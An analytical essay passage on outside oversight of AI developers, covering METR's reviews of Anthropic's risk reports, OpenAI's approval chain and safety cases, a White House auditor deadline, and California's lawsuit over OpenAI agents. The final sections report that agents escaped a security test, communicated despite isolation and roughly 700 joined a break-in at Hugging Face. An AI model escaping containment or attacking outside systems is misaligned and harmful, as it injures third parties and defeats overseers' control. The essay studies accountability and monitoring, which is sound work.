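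In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

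METR and Anthropic agreed on the conclusion but disagreed about what supported it. Limited capability protects people only until somebody builds a more capable model, and the argument for safety would then rest more heavily on monitoring. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR's reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. They did not run tests or search logs, and they described the review as relatively lightweight. Their access was minimal by the standards of bank supervision, yet it was enough to change their view of a central safeguard, which is good evidence for the value of outside access. One case can't show that withheld evidence is usually unfavourable, but it does show that a careful reader of the public version could have been too reassured about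 the monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks. Readers can credit Anthropic for publishing criticism, but its veto power makes it hard to know what they would have learned about a harsher review.

In November METR published a deeper investigation, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive access to non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had reworded it in its August report. Mowshowitz had found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He expects any leading developer to change, or find a way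 round, a threshold that a model crosses in a way that seems harmless. That would sometimes be sensible, since early thresholds are often crude, but a bank whose fraud losses exceeded a regulator's limit could not redefine the limit.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say that the redactions mattered. In METR's earlier pilot at four companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the redacted information was mostly unimportant to the conclusions. Giving an evaluator more access can therefore leave outsiders with less evidence they can check.

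Amodei has promised METR and similar evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bank supervisors also keep secrets, but they can act on what they learn. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

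Gyges is right that METR has no formal authority over Anthropic. In Bovens's terms, METR can ask questions and pass judgement, but Anthropic has a duty to answer only because it chose to accept one, and any consequences depend on who reads the review. The claim that METR can't be a meaningful check goes too far, since METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's arguments in its reviews, and its request for transcripts led to the discovery of a break-in. Formal power doesn't guarantee results either, as the OCC's oversight of TD Bank showed.

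Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can also ask for an outside review of the risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

OpenAI is trying a similar arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first evaluators. Its protocols cover a secure place to work on site, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

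### Who signs off at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out controls for research, staff use and public release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test whether the containment holds.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an aspiration and their rigor in those industries as hard to match. A safety case could become the thick file that Power warned about. It will be more useful if it includes claims that critics can test. OpenAI's governance framework already calls for a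 written justification of each accepted risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then approves or rejects the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

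This arrangement is clearer than at many banks, because one identifiable office makes the final decision. But everyone in the chain is part of the company, and the person who signs off on the risk is also responsible for the company's growth. OpenAI could show that the advisory group provides what American bank regulators call "effective challenge" by publishing how often leadership rejects the group's advice and whether leadership's decisions were more or less cautious. A low rejection rate would be ambiguous, as it is for a bank's fraud rules.

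OpenAI sometimes reaches conclusions that create work for it. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported test results that it said supported the rating. An inconvenient finding that an outsider confirms is better evidence of honest judgement than a convenient one. But a "Critical" rating also advertises how capable a model is, so it partly serves the company's interests.

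### Outside auditors by the end of December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to an early December Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This might involve outsiders in judging the companies' risks. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

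The companies have to choose their auditors a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. A developer could meet the deadline by hiring a firm to confirm only that a monitoring system exists and that staff followed the procedure. Such an audit would not have revealed the weakness METR saw at Anthropic. To find it, an auditor would need the withheld examples and permission to test how much known misconduct the monitor catches. The audit's value would also depend on whether the company could dismiss an auditor who reported bad results or block the report's publication.

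### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California sued to hold OpenAI accountable for a July incident in which the company's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

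OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them while running with reduced safeguards so that they could be tested fully. It also says nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face. On Matthias's argument, the incident might open a responsibility gap, because nobody could have predicted what 700 agents would do together. Königs's example of a careless engineer suggests a simpler way to decide the case, which is that OpenAI was at fault if it should have known that agents trained to attack computers might escape from that test, even if it could not have foreseen the victim.

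The case will probably depend on what OpenAI knew about its containment, what its monitors reported and who read the reports. A lawsuit can help establish these facts because a state that sues can seek documents and sworn testimony through the court, while an invited evaluator has to ask the company for them. Robodebt officials gave their fullest answers once a royal commission could compel them to testify.

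OpenAI has not tried to blame its agents for the break-in, which it called a "warning shot". A ruling for California would establish that a developer that contains its agents badly is liable for what they do. A ruling for OpenAI would not necessarily mean that the software was responsible, because the court could find that the company took reasonable care. If the two sides settle, as JPMorgan and TD Bank did with their regulators, OpenAI may pay without anyone deciding how much care was enough, or whether the person who approved the test should have stopped it.
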